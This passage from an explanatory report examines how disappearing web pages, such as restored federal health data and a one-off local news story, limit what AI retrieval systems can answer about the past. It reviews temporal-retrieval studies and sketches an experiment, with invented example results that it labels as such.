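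That month, federal officials also settled a lawsuit by the Washington State Medical Association and others (PBS's *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites*, 2025). They agreed to restore health pages as they were on January 29, 2025, with a notice that the information might change again (AONL's *Court order prompts HHS to restore public health webpages*).

Researchers saved other material themselves, including EJScreen, a federal map of environmental risks, which they copied to a Harvard data archive. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* calls such efforts incomplete at best, partly because the law often requires policymakers to use official federal sources. A regulator may therefore be unable to use an archived copy that could still help a historian.

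The case strongly supports the second and third premises. It supports the fourth less strongly, because archives, courts and volunteers recovered a good deal. These were prominent pages that many people were watching.

### A local story with one report

Local news rarely gets that attention. In this invented example, a town's only newspaper reports in 2014 that the council has approved houses on a former landfill despite an engineer's warning about gas. No other outlet covers the meeting. In 2026, a resident asks an AI system whether the council knew of the risk.

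| State of the article | What the AI system can use |
|---|---|
| Online and open to its crawler | The article, if the search finds it |
| Online but closed to its crawler | Other pages, unless the AI company has a licence |
| Offline, with a snapshot | The snapshot, if it already has the address |
| Offline, without a snapshot | Other pages, and perhaps traces in its training data |

In the last three rows, a search may return the developer's brochure and the council's current page about the neighborhood. Both are real and relevant, but neither mentions the engineer. The model's training is also unlikely to supply a fact that appeared in only one article. The system may then answer that it found no record of a warning, and the resident could easily take this to mean that there was none.

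The information may still exist offline. The council may have minutes, the engineer may have kept the report, and a library may hold the printed newspaper. A person who knew what to look for could find them, but a reader couldn't tell from the AI answer that a search was worthwhile.

Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, according to Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026). These links show that people depend on old news, but not how many articles are the only account of an event. Counts of dead links and of the hundreds of news sites that limit the Internet Archive don't measure that number either, so the size of the local problem is unknown.

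### How well do AI systems answer questions about the past?

When a question gives a past date, most current models can answer for that date if they know the subject well. In their study of Vietnam's 2025 reform, Phan and Nguyen also asked 11 models about addresses "as of January 2025", six months before the provinces changed. Nine gave only the old province, the correct answer for that date, on 88% to 100% of questions. GPT-6-Luna and HY4 did so on only about 45%. The old provinces are well documented, so the models might do much worse on an obscure event.

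Describing how people once thought is hard for language models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether models' answers fit the period. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probabilities they assigned to answers, but commercial models were better at writing their own answers. None of the models represented the past in a fully convincing way.

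A search can miss an old article that is still in the index because the user asks in modern words. *HistoRAG* (2026) tested retrieval from the archive of the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, using terms for computerization from different periods. The choice of terms changed which decades the results came from, in ways that a researcher could not predict or control. Searching each period separately ensured that every period appeared in the results.

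The date range also has to suit the question. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that classifies a question as being about the present, the past or neither, then chooses which dates to search. In one test, it clearly outperformed a system that gave documents less weight as they aged. That second system matched the expected answer only 23% of the time.

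Answering legal questions requires both old and new sources, because a ruling may have been good law for decades before another court overruled it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reviews research in which models became less accurate as the time between the original ruling and the overruling decision grew.

### What happens when an index lacks the older documents?

No published experiment seems to have removed only the older documents from an index and measured how the answers changed. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) comes closest. It gave models a collection of facts dated from January 2024 to October 2025, and some of its questions were about earlier events, such as who was the richest person in the world in March 2014.

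| Model | Before 2024, no retrieval | Before 2024, with retrieval | 2024–25, no retrieval | 2024–25, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 10% | 15% | 87% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56% | 27% | 11% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 11% | 11% | 80% |

The last two columns cover questions that a single fact could answer. Retrieval from the newer facts greatly improved the models' answers to these questions but made them much worse on earlier events.

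GPT-4o could still produce many of the older facts without retrieving them. Liu and colleagues also built a system that prompts the model to recall relevant earlier events and puts them on a timeline with the retrieved ones. With this system, GPT-4o answered 64% of the older questions correctly, but only 6% when they left out the recall step. An index of recent material can therefore keep a model from using facts it learned in training. The models tested are old, and newer ones may be less affected. Liu and colleagues also did not test an index that included the older facts, so their results do not show how much including them would have helped.

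Other systems fail more safely when a source is missing. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that answered 50 questions, each of which depended on one scientific paper. When its developers removed the 49 source papers, the assistant mostly declined to answer. They had built it to read the source in full and to report when the collection didn't contain one. They chose which papers to remove based on the questions, regardless of the papers' age.

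*LENS* (2026) includes the reverse test, in which the index lacks newer documents. Two ordinary retrieval systems lost about 28 percentage points of accuracy on questions about the missing material.

A direct test of the harm could combine parts of these studies:

1. **Build a fixed index of dated pages.** *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) shows one way, with about 20 million captured news pages and old revisions of Wikipedia articles. Its ranking uses only this archive, so the same search always gives the same results.
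2. **Write the questions.** They should cover the four kinds that need older pages, along with current and unchanging facts for comparison. The answers should come from records outside the index, such as printed newspapers.
3. **Make two reduced copies of the index.** One would lack the older pages that have since gone offline or closed to crawlers. The other would lack the same number of pages on the same subjects, chosen without regard to age.
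4. **Ask each question several times with each index.** AI answers vary even when nothing changes, a problem that *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) takes into account in its audit of how answers change with the documents available. Graders who do not know which index a system used should record whether each answer is right, wrong or a refusal.

The list of removed pages should come from pages that have actually disappeared. The LongEval web collection, for example, recorded 1.7 million deleted documents over time, according to *Counterfactual Query Rewriting to Use Historical Relevance Feedback* (2025). But the collection's versions run only from mid-2022 to mid-2023, and a document missing from a later version may still be online, so researchers would have to check.

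The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Questions | Full index | Random pages removed | Lost older pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past advice and events | 80% | 76% | 58% |
| Current facts | 85% | 83% | 88% |

Removing any pages lowers accuracy on questions about the past by 4 points, while removing the lost older pages lowers it by 22, so 18 points of that drop would be due to which pages disappeared. On questions about current facts, removing the same older pages would raise accuracy by 3 points, because the system could no longer take wrong answers from outdated pages.
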